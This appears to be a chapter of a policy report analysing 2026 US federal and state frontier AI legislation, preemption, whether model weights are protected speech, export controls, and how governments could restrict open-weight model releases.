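Hedlin argues that the United States and China would find it easier to agree on safety standards for open models if American companies also published frontier ones. Both governments would then be limiting their own companies, and Beijing would have less reason to suspect that an American proposal was meant to hold China back. The fairness argument is persuasive, but American companies would have to publish models well ahead of Amazon's Ergo. If they did so before they had working methods for making open models safer, they would add to the danger that the standards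 were supposed to limit.

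## Would a federal law in the United States replace the state rules?

The United States has no national safety standard for frontier models that it could bring to talks with China. American developers are subject to state laws, mainly those of California, New York and Illinois, and to a federal review that no statute requires. Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one, and until the summer of 2026 most federal proposals would have blocked at least some of them. But as of December, none of the three leading bills would stop states from requiring more than the federal government does.

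### How preemption works

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws the statute preempts, or overrides. If it doesn't, a court may still find a state law preempted because nobody could obey both laws, because the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or because Congress has regulated the subject so thoroughly that states can't add their own rules.

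For developers, much depends on whether Congress sets a floor, which states can add to, or a ceiling, which they can't exceed. Suppose it required a yearly audit of every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. California could add its proposed power to order an emergency shutdown only if that requirement were a floor. Congress can also bar state laws without replacing them with federal rules.

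A president cannot do any of this by executive order. An order instructs federal agencies, and it has to rest on a power the Constitution or Congress has given the president. Agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only on subjects Congress has put under their authority, and Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. But an order can direct government lawyers to challenge state laws in court. President Trump's order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce.

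Developers must obey a state law until a court blocks it or a legislature changes it. The order did not deter New York, which finished amending its RAISE Act three months later, or Illinois, which adopted SB 315 that July.

### May states burden interstate commerce?

The task force's argument rests on the Constitution, which gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not interfere with that commerce too much, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that several state AI bills exceeded this limit. They were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial stake in startups.

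Under this doctrine, a state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, and few AI laws do so. A state also may not burden interstate commerce in a way that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefit, a test from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*. Some courts have struck down state laws for controlling transactions that took place entirely outside the state.

The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. The Court upheld the ban, refusing to treat a state law as invalid just because it affects business in other states. It also stressed that farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate line for California, or stop selling there. Higher costs were not enough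 to defeat the law when producers could pass some of them on to customers.

The doctrine survived, though, and Perault and Ramaswamy count six of the nine justices as wanting to keep the *Pike* test. Chief Justice John Roberts and three others took the pork producers' burden seriously, citing a 9.2% cost increase and effects on farmers who never sold to California. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it controlled sales between companies outside the state.

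Unlike a pork farmer, an open developer can't keep a separate version for New York or leave the New York market, because anyone there can download the file. Perault and Ramaswamy add that forbidding use in New York would achieve little, since users could easily evade the ban. A court might give weight to this difference from the pork case.

But an open developer can still take the farmer's first option and follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. The burden depends on the law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three frontier laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company with over $500 million in revenue can write those documents once and adapt them cheaply. Perault and Ramaswamy worried most about startups, and they criticised the RAISE Act when it still banned unreasonably risky deployment. New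 York has since dropped the ban and confined most duties to large companies. A judge weighing a few reports against preventing mass deaths would probably not find the burden clearly excessive.

The original California AI Transparency Act would be a better target for a lawsuit, because its duty to revoke licences would have forced some open developers to change their terms for users everywhere, with little benefit to Californians. Even if that lawsuit succeeded, the court would strike down only one duty in one state, and it could not replace the patchwork with a national rule.

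### From a moratorium to a federal floor

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, with almost no federal rules to replace them, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. By November, Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The executive order followed in December, and in March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress to override state regulation of AI development.

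Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a preemption bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and wrote that the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her. The two released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names four more sponsors, two from each party.

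Unlike the moratorium, this draft would have set federal rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's duties largely mirrored those in the state frontier laws, such as publishing a safety framework and reviewing it every year. The draft would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, in the wording reported by ArcaMax, a news syndication site. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours.

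The word "development" would have created legal uncertainty for open models. A state rule on training data plainly regulates development. A rule on publishing weights might regulate development or distribution, and much of California's SB 53 applies when a company deploys a model. Developers and states could have spent much of the three years arguing in court about where development ends.

That same week a leading AI developer proposed a more orderly exchange, which it called "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes the state laws as a possible blueprint. It notes that the more modest state bills, which resembled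 what companies already did, became law while the toughest ones failed. Copying the enacted laws would spare developers from learning a new system, but it would also lock in rules that suited the industry in 2025 unless Congress or an agency kept them up to date.

Obernolte and Trahan then rewrote their bill and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). This version would have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That provision replaced a temporary bar on laws about development. States would have kept their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. Trahan's office credits the change with winning over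 Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticised the June draft.

If "new" meant adopted after the federal act, the three existing state laws would have survived, but California could not have enacted the safety standards and shutdown orders that Governor Newsom's administration recommended in November. The bill would have protected open developers from the most threatening of the proposed state rules, but left in place most of the ones that already trouble them. For example, age checks for Linux concern child safety, and labels on AI-generated images are also unrelated to catastrophic risk. State rules on these subjects could still have conflicted.

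A Senate draft in September went back to broader preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. The next month, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it was a "unifying, preemptive statute", because a patchwork is costly and confusing.

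Londono's argument is persuasive where state laws conflict or where small companies have to track dozens of them. Perault and Ramaswamy report that states enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2024, while Congress enacted none. The argument is less persuasive for the three frontier laws, which hardly conflict and mostly apply to companies with large legal departments. A federal ceiling on those laws would save the companies some money, but it would make Congress solely responsible for keeping up with AI, and no serious bill was introduced there until 2026.

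### The bills in December 2026

By the end of the year, supporters of a federal floor had the advantage. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

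| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger state laws | Ceiling: no new state duties on catastrophic risk | Floor: states may go further | Floor: states may go further | Floor: states may go further |
| Permission to release | No general licence | No general licence | Approval required for advanced models | Models must meet federal safety standards |
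| Who evaluates | Licensed private organisations assess the largest developers | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to stop a model | Emergency order against imminent catastrophic risk | Government may block dangerous models | Government may refuse approval | Commerce Secretary may block a release, with emergency powers almost at once |

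The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three current bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor, though Trahan has said the two are still talking. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with formal support from both parties. Its sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, who published the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

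In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Maloy's support shows that a federal floor can appeal to Republicans who care about their states' powers.

A federal law that set only minimum standards would not replace the state rules, so for a time it would add a fourth set of frontier AI rules to the existing three. It could still reduce duplication if it required a thorough framework and a single format for incident reports, because states could then accept those documents instead of asking for their own. But states would not have to accept them, and could still add a shutdown power or stricter tests.

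None of these bills is likely to pass in its present form soon. Any that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats, who have been warier of preemption than Republicans, will then be in a stronger position. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Developers will therefore probably work under the state laws through at least 2027, unless a court intervenes.

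### How the FRONTIER Act would treat published weights

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how a federal statute could handle open models. Its definitions do not exempt them, and, like SB 53, it counts publishing a model's weights as deploying the model.

The bill also covers companies that sell access to a model before publishing its weights. It lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a significant change in deployment that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is sensible, because tests of the hosted version would have counted filters and account checks that disappear once people can run the model themselves. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service for eleven days before publishing the weights. Under a rule like this, a company in its position would need to assess the model again without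 those protections.

The bill repeats a weakness of California's SB 53 in how it treats fine-tuning. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes the original training run, so a startup that made small changes to a very large open model could count as a frontier developer. The startup would still avoid the heaviest duties. A company must publish a framework and hire a yearly auditor only if, over the previous three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Licensed organisations would assess only companies that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

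Because a company has to meet both conditions, one that spent $2 billion on a model and gave it away could avoid the framework duty as long as it earned little. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute threshold of 10²⁶ by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, as the open-weight Kimi K2.5 suggests they might, the regulator would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold.

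The bill could also perversely count more safety incidents against developers with stricter licences. Its definition of a safety incident includes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights and, unlike California's law, doesn't require that anyone be harmed. If a model above the threshold had a licence like Ergo's, each copy with its safeguards removed might count as an incident. A developer that used Apache 2.0 would have no such incidents, because that licence authorises every change. Legislators could correct this by limiting the definition to weights the developer has not published, as the bill's cybersecurity rule already does.

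Assessors would have reason to be cautious about open releases. The government would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Assessors will hesitate to rely on a model's refusals if they know anyone can remove them. But the bill would define acceptable protection by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore count the research and competition that come from open release as benefits, which a test of danger alone would not allow.

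A model statute by Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, distinguishes more carefully between the ways a company can supply an AI model: open-weights release, open-source release that includes code and training data, access through the company's servers, and distribution on people's devices. With definitions like these, Congress could say which duties apply to each kind of release, instead of leaving regulators and courts to work it out.

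### Would federal approval end open release?

A law can stop open release without mentioning it, an objection Nobel and colleagues made to SB 1047. The objection is stronger against a system in which the government must be satisfied before a model is released.

Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would have to approve an advanced model before its release. The regulator could later reverse its approval of a closed model, but approval of published weights is permanent in practice. A careful regulator would therefore demand more evidence from an open developer, and might refuse the open release of a model that it would allow as a closed service. This caution would be justified for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but excessive for one whose worst misuse is writing more convincing spam emails.

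An approval system also has to cover altered versions of a model. Requiring separate permission for every fine-tuned copy would prevent hobbyists and small companies from adapting models above the threshold, and would be almost impossible to enforce. Approval of the original could instead cover everything people made from it, but evaluators would then have to fine-tune the model themselves to look for the worst an attacker could do with it. This second approach is much better for open developers, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show that it is feasible.

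The SAFE AI Act would come close to setting up the same licensing system. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them, and that models would have to meet government safety standards. Whether an open model could pass would depend on those standards. If they were based on what a model can do after an attacker has removed its safeguards, most open models would still pass, because most are not dangerous enough to fail. If they required a developer to monitor every user, or to be able to withdraw the model, developers could no longer openly release any model the standards covered.

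The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule could deter open release even if the draft's standards did not, because a developer can limit its exposure for agents it runs, but not for agents that strangers build from unlimited copies of its model. Congress could avoid this by making whoever operates the agent liable.

The three sponsors did not mention open weights when they announced the outline in November. Jacobs described the power to stop models as "targeted emergency authority" for cases of "serious and immediate danger", and Beyer invited experts to comment on the text. This offers some reassurance against an arbitrary ban. Open developers have more to fear from the ordinary standards than from the emergency power, because the standards would govern far more releases and the regulator would write them after the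 bill had passed.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), published in September, Senator Schiff had earlier called for a different safeguard, a law that would place independent monitors inside every AI company to evaluate and report risks. Like outside audits, this would work for an open developer only until it published the model.

### The federal review that already exists

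The Trump administration has acted without waiting for Congress. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for developing, publishing or distributing a model. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them.

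*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes what followed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing such models but declined to publish it.

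The Center, a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of the president, calls this arrangement voluntary in name only. The sequence of events supports that description, since a company that has just watched a rival lose its products would find it hard to refuse a request. Hashim and colleagues, who write from a different perspective, say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

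The framework's text is secret, so the public does not know whether it covers open-weight models. The Center says the framework covers models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones. By that description, an open model from an American company would be reviewed only if it was at the frontier. Ergo, which was about six months behind when Amazon released it, would not be reviewed. But a definition that moves with the frontier can miss dangerous models. GLM-5.3 was also months behind when researchers used it to attack Firefox.

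The administration's methods would also work differently on an open model. The administration could ask a company such as Meta to delay publication, and Meta could give the weights to selected partners first, much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. After publication, the government would have little leverage because it could no longer force the model off the market. Chinese developers have even less reason to cooperate, though American officials can still pressure the companies that host their models in the United States.

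Secrecy is a problem even for people who think the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. The Center warns that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's, and outsiders couldn't check the reasons. It wants any restriction, including one on open-weight models, to be publicly disclosed and open to court review.

The July FRONTIER Act would have provided much of that protection. A developer facing an emergency order could have asked for a fast hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have had to justify the order, and then gone to a federal court in Washington. Congress would have received a copy of every order. The government could not have used any other power to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who disobeyed an order would have faced a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

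These procedures could matter more to open developers than to closed ones. A company that wins its case after a month can switch a closed model back on and recover most of its customers, but an open developer that is delayed by a month may find that a competitor has published a better model. However, if the government is right about the danger but acts a day after the weights go online, winning in court will not help it recover the weights.

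## Can a government stop the publication of weights?

The American government could order a company such as Meta not to publish a model, and Meta would probably obey while its lawyers challenged the order. They could argue that publishing weights is a form of speech, and that export law, the most likely basis for such an order, doesn't cover published material. If a Chinese company had already published a model, officials would also have to stop people from using copies that anyone can download.

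### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment protects speech from the government, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before someone publishes. The closest precedents concern encryption software in the 1990s. The government feared that foreign armies and criminals would use it to hide their messages.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it with other researchers. The State Department classed it as a munition, so he needed a licence to export it. The Commerce Department later took over the rules and counted posting such a program online as an export, although printed copies generally needed no licence.

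In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can also control a computer. The majority answered that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech. The dissenting judge thought that exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people who want such a program want to encrypt messages, not read the code.

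The court withdrew the opinion later that year, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, so other courts may find it persuasive but need not follow it. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, reached a similar result in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider the code's function when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met this standard.

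This reasoning fits weights badly. People write and read source code, but weights come from training, and nobody can read an idea off a list of 2.8 trillion numbers. The nearest equivalent in the encryption cases is object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether object code is speech, and added that much software surely isn't expressive. Weights may have an even weaker claim to be speech, because object code is at least a translation of something a person wrote.

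The best argument on the other side is that researchers use weights to communicate. A scientist who reports that filtered training data makes a model safer can publish the weights so that others can check the result, which a written description would not allow. Few people can make sense of the file directly, but that may not matter. The Sixth Circuit pointed out that musicians communicate through scores even though most of the public can't read them. But musicians can read a score directly, while even experts understand weights mostly by running the model and observing what it does.

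Courts could therefore give more protection to weights that a university publishes with a paper than to weights that a company distributes as a product. Much would depend on the evidence. Bernstein submitted many expert statements about how cryptographers use source code, and the government offered no evidence to rebut them. A developer would need similar evidence about weights, and the government would probably try to rebut it.

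A law that required permission to publish only weights would be easier to defend than one that covered a whole release like Ai2's Olmo, which includes training code. Training code is ordinary source code and has much stronger protection than weights.

Under *Junger*, marginal risk would also be part of the constitutional argument. The government could use the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 as evidence that the harm is real. It would find it harder to show that its order would reduce the harm if people could already download an equally capable Chinese model. An order against a model far ahead of anything published would be easier to justify.

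### What a licensing scheme would need

The encryption rules failed in *Bernstein* largely because of their licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific criteria. They had 90 days to decide but could refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

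The Ninth Circuit compared these rules with three safeguards that the Supreme Court had set out in 1965, in *Freedman v. Maryland*:

- the government may hold up publication only for a short, specified time;
- a court must be able to review the decision quickly;
- the government must go to court to stop the publication and must prove its case there.

Judges disagree about whether every licensing scheme must include the third safeguard. The Ninth Circuit didn't need to decide, because the encryption rules lacked the first two.

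*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because the protections place little burden on the government, and a system without them could be struck down in its first lawsuit. A licensing law could name the dangerous abilities that justify refusing a license, require testers to measure them with the model's safeguards removed, and give officials perhaps 30 days to decide.

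Rules for weights need to make the developer hold the files back while a court considers the case, because a ruling for the government would be useless once people had copies. This matters less for most other publications. *Freedman* allows a short delay of this kind. The fast hearings in the July version of the FRONTIER Act came fairly close to meeting these requirements, but a confidential letter to one company or a review under a secret framework would not meet them.

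The government can sometimes stop a publication on national security grounds, but under the standard that the Ninth Circuit quoted, the publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A model that helps someone make a pathogen could cause irreparable damage, but the government would struggle to prove that the damage was certain or immediate, because someone would first have to decide to use the model that way and then succeed in the laboratory. The test in *Junger* is much easier for the government to meet. If courts treat weights as speech, their choice between these two standards could decide the case.

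### Where export law stops

Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. It can act very quickly by sending a single company a confidential "is informed" letter that requires a licence for a particular export, and it does not have to consult the public first.

However, the regulations exclude published material. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that section 734.7 exempts widely disseminated software and that this exemption reflects First Amendment values. Therefore, neither Ai2 nor someone who downloads its Olmo model in Nairobi needs a US export licence.

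The Commerce Department could narrow the exemption to exclude weights. In the 1990s it applied no such exemption to encryption software, so a program needed a licence even if it was already public. A similar rule for weights would face the arguments that Bernstein and Junger made.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion put model weights on the export control list for the first time, but only those of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted all published models because officials judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because officials assumed nobody would bother to steal it.

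Under this rule, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for anyone to download. China's draft export rules make the same odd distinction. It is reasonable only if the aim is to stop a rival from stealing a valuable secret, because a published model is no longer secret. The rule would also have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved.

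The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025. The consultancy inno3 thinks a simple policy statement could revive it. Even if revived, the rule would not restrict open models unless the department rewrote it.

Export law could still apply before a model is published. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. The Commerce Department could require a licence before a company sent unpublished weights to a foreign partner or let a foreign employee in California work with them. The employee's access could require a licence because the regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the researchers a company needs to fix a dangerous model.

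It is less clear whether a control on unpublished weights could stop a company from publishing them. The company would argue that the regulations exempt publication, while the government would argue that the weights were still controlled when the company uploaded them, so the upload needed a licence. The encryption rules avoided this dispute by defining posting on the internet as an export, and a government that wanted to stop publication would be wise to do the same for weights.

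| Point of control | Legal position in late 2026 | Effect on open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished weights | No general control since May 2025, but the Commerce Department can send a letter to one company | Might delay or block a release by an American developer |
| Chips | New limits since November on sales to data centres abroad | Slow the training of future models; published ones still run |
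| Cloud computing | Traditionally not an export; the House passed a bill in January to change that | Could keep foreign developers and users off American machines |
| Named companies | The Entity List requires licences for exports to the companies on it | Cuts a developer off from American supplies but leaves its files online |

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted sales of American AI chips to other companies' data centres in countries under an arms embargo, and required licences for five more countries. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*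 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) says the aim is to stop Chinese AI companies from using the chips remotely. Selling a chip abroad is clearly an export, so the department can limit remote use without first showing that remote use is itself an export.

Chip controls can delay the next Kimi model, but they apply whether the model a developer plans to publish is dangerous or harmless.

### A directive that depended on servers

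The June 2026 directive against Anthropic shows how much easier it is to withdraw a closed model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a Commerce Department letter that arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June required the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

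The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks said the workaround made a cyber weapon possible, while Anthropic said it had exposed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the administration withdrew the export controls on 30 June after a review. Users began to regain access the next day.

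The directive was effective, but its legal basis was weak. The regulations apply to a "release" of technology, which normally means handing over something like source code. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and had said that potential access to technology was not a release. The department might answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, because people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A company that had lost access to the models sued the government on 23 June.

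With an order about weights, the department could argue much more easily that sending someone the weights releases the technology, but it would have to issue the order before publication. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights a week before the letter, the exemption for published material would probably have covered them. The government therefore has to know about an open release in advance to stop it. It can learn of an American company's plans through testing or a filing requirement, but Moonshot has no duty to tell American officials what it is about to upload.

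### What a ban could achieve through hosts

Once a model is public, a ban has to work mainly through the companies that store it or run it for customers. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes banning open models in general but wants the government to test them and prohibit those that fail, and thinks a ban that works through these companies would be worthwhile. People normally download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or use them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all four companies. A ban would not eliminate the model, but ordinary companies would stop using it, and everyone else would have to look for it on illegal online markets.

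The usual objection to a ban is that weights spread around the world in minutes, so it would stop only law-abiding people. MacCarthy replies that critics say the same about gun control, and that governments prohibit many things that determined criminals can still get. This is a fair reply to the claim that an imperfect ban is useless, but how much a ban would help still depends on who the likely attackers are and what the model allows them to do.

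Suppose the government had banned GLM-5.3 the day after its release. Hugging Face could have deleted the files, and American companies could have stopped offering the model through their websites. People who only knew how to use the model through a website would have lost access. But a skilled criminal could have kept a copy and run it on processors rented from a company in another country.

The criminal might even have rented the machines in the United States. A company that offers GLM-5.3 as a service knows which model it is running, but one that only rents out machines may see only that a customer is using them heavily. It could compare stored files with a list of banned ones, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so an altered copy would not match. Closer inspection would invade the privacy that leads many customers to run their own models. A ban should therefore require more of companies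 that knowingly offer a model than of those that only rent out machines. California's rule on image generators that don't mark their output already makes a host responsible only for those it knowingly offers.

Partial enforcement does most to reduce harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud or fake intimate images. If nine in ten potential users give up, much of the harm disappears. Partial enforcement protects less against a catastrophe that one person could cause. It still reduces the number of potential attackers, but those who take the trouble to find a banned model are probably the most determined, and perhaps the most capable. A ban enforced through hosts is therefore a poor substitute for stopping a release when the danger is a pathogen, although it may still be better than leaving the model easy to download.

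A ban would also keep the model from people defending against cyberattacks, and Hugging Face relied on open models after its break-in in July. Security researchers would need an exception, and officials would have to decide who qualified. For an ordinary open model, these drawbacks would easily outweigh the benefits, so a ban makes sense only for a model that has failed a serious test.

The government may not yet have such a test for open models. MacCarthy understood in August that the administration's secret review of frontier models left them out. CAISI evaluates Chinese open models and reports what they can do, but it doesn't pass or fail them. MacCarthy argues that the United States gives up leverage by exempting open models, because a Chinese developer that wanted American customers would have a reason to accept testing if market access depended on it. Moonshot would have that reason,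 since it requires large hosts to sign a contract before they sell access to K3. A developer that earns nothing from American hosts would have less reason to accept testing.

### Keeping Chinese models out of the American market

Some American politicians want to ban models because of where they come from, whether or not they are dangerous. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed policymakers in Washington, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China. Read literally, the bill could make it a crime for a student to download DeepSeek's weights for a class project. Congress has not passed it, and it too will lapse in January.

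Banning models by country of origin is a crude way to reduce danger. Such a ban would have covered K3, whose hacking skills were well below those of the best American models, but allowed an American open model with the same skills. Supporters can also point to political censorship in the weights or poor security, but a business can test for both before it uses a model.

The administration has considered using trade blacklists instead. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In response, China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security, according to the state-run Global Times (*US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting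 DeepSeek*, 2026).

The threat returned after K3 appeared and Anthropic complained about distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that, as of mid-October, the government had still not put Chinese open-weight developers on the list over those complaints.

Adding a company to the Entity List would also affect its published models less than people might expect from a "blacklist". The list restricts what people send to a company, such as chips, software and technical help, and an American who downloads K3 from Hugging Face sends Moonshot nothing. A listing could still affect American users, mostly by making American hosts cautious. Hosts would have to check whether any technical cooperation with Moonshot needed a licence, and many would prefer to drop the model.

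The president also has emergency powers over foreign technology. Executive Order 13873, issued in 2019, allows the government to act against foreign adversaries' communications technology and services in the United States. The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers the order a poor basis for the Fable directive, partly because it was designed for imports. That design would make it a better fit for a Chinese model. But the emergency law behind the order doesn't allow the president to restrict "informational materials", and an American host could argue that published weights qualify. The host could also make the free speech argument on its own behalf. In *Bernstein* the court was concerned with the rights of the American who wanted to publish, and Hugging Face would be a more sympathetic plaintiff than Moonshot.

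The US government has so far preferred measures that avoid these questions. Zhou describes a mix of technical defences against distillation, bans on government purchases of Chinese models, and support for American competitors. A purchasing ban is easy to defend because the government is only choosing its own suppliers, and officials can enforce it through contracts. But private companies and individuals can still download the same models.

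## How far do the rules differ for the same model?

Since the American government has not banned open models, most developers face ordinary duties from several governments at once. Lawyers disagree about how much those duties differ. When Illinois adopted its frontier AI law in July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine called the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. Levi and colleagues, at another law firm, wrote that the Illinois law added to "an emerging patchwork". Which description is right depends largely on who has to comply.

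### Two invented releases

Suppose an American company with revenue above $500 million trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It publishes the weights under Apache 2.0 in February 2028, after all the duties in the three state laws have taken effect. A five-person firm downloads the model and fine-tunes it into a friendly homework tutor for teenagers, using 1% as much computing (2 × 10²⁴ operations). The firm publishes the fine-tuned weights and runs the tutor as a paid chatbot.

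| | Large developer | Five-person tutoring firm |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework; transparency report with risk summaries; regular summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days; training-data summary | Probably no frontier duties; probably a training-data summary; chatbot rules |
| New York | Much the same framework, report and summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; ownership statement every two years; a share of the regulator's costs | Probably no frontier duties |
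| Illinois | As in New York, but with a yearly ownership statement, machine-readable risk summaries and a yearly independent audit | Possibly a short transparency report and incident reports |
| European Union | Risk assessment and mitigation; incident reports; cybersecurity; technical documentation; copyright policy; training-content summary; a representative | No duties for the model; must tell users they are talking to a machine and mark the output |
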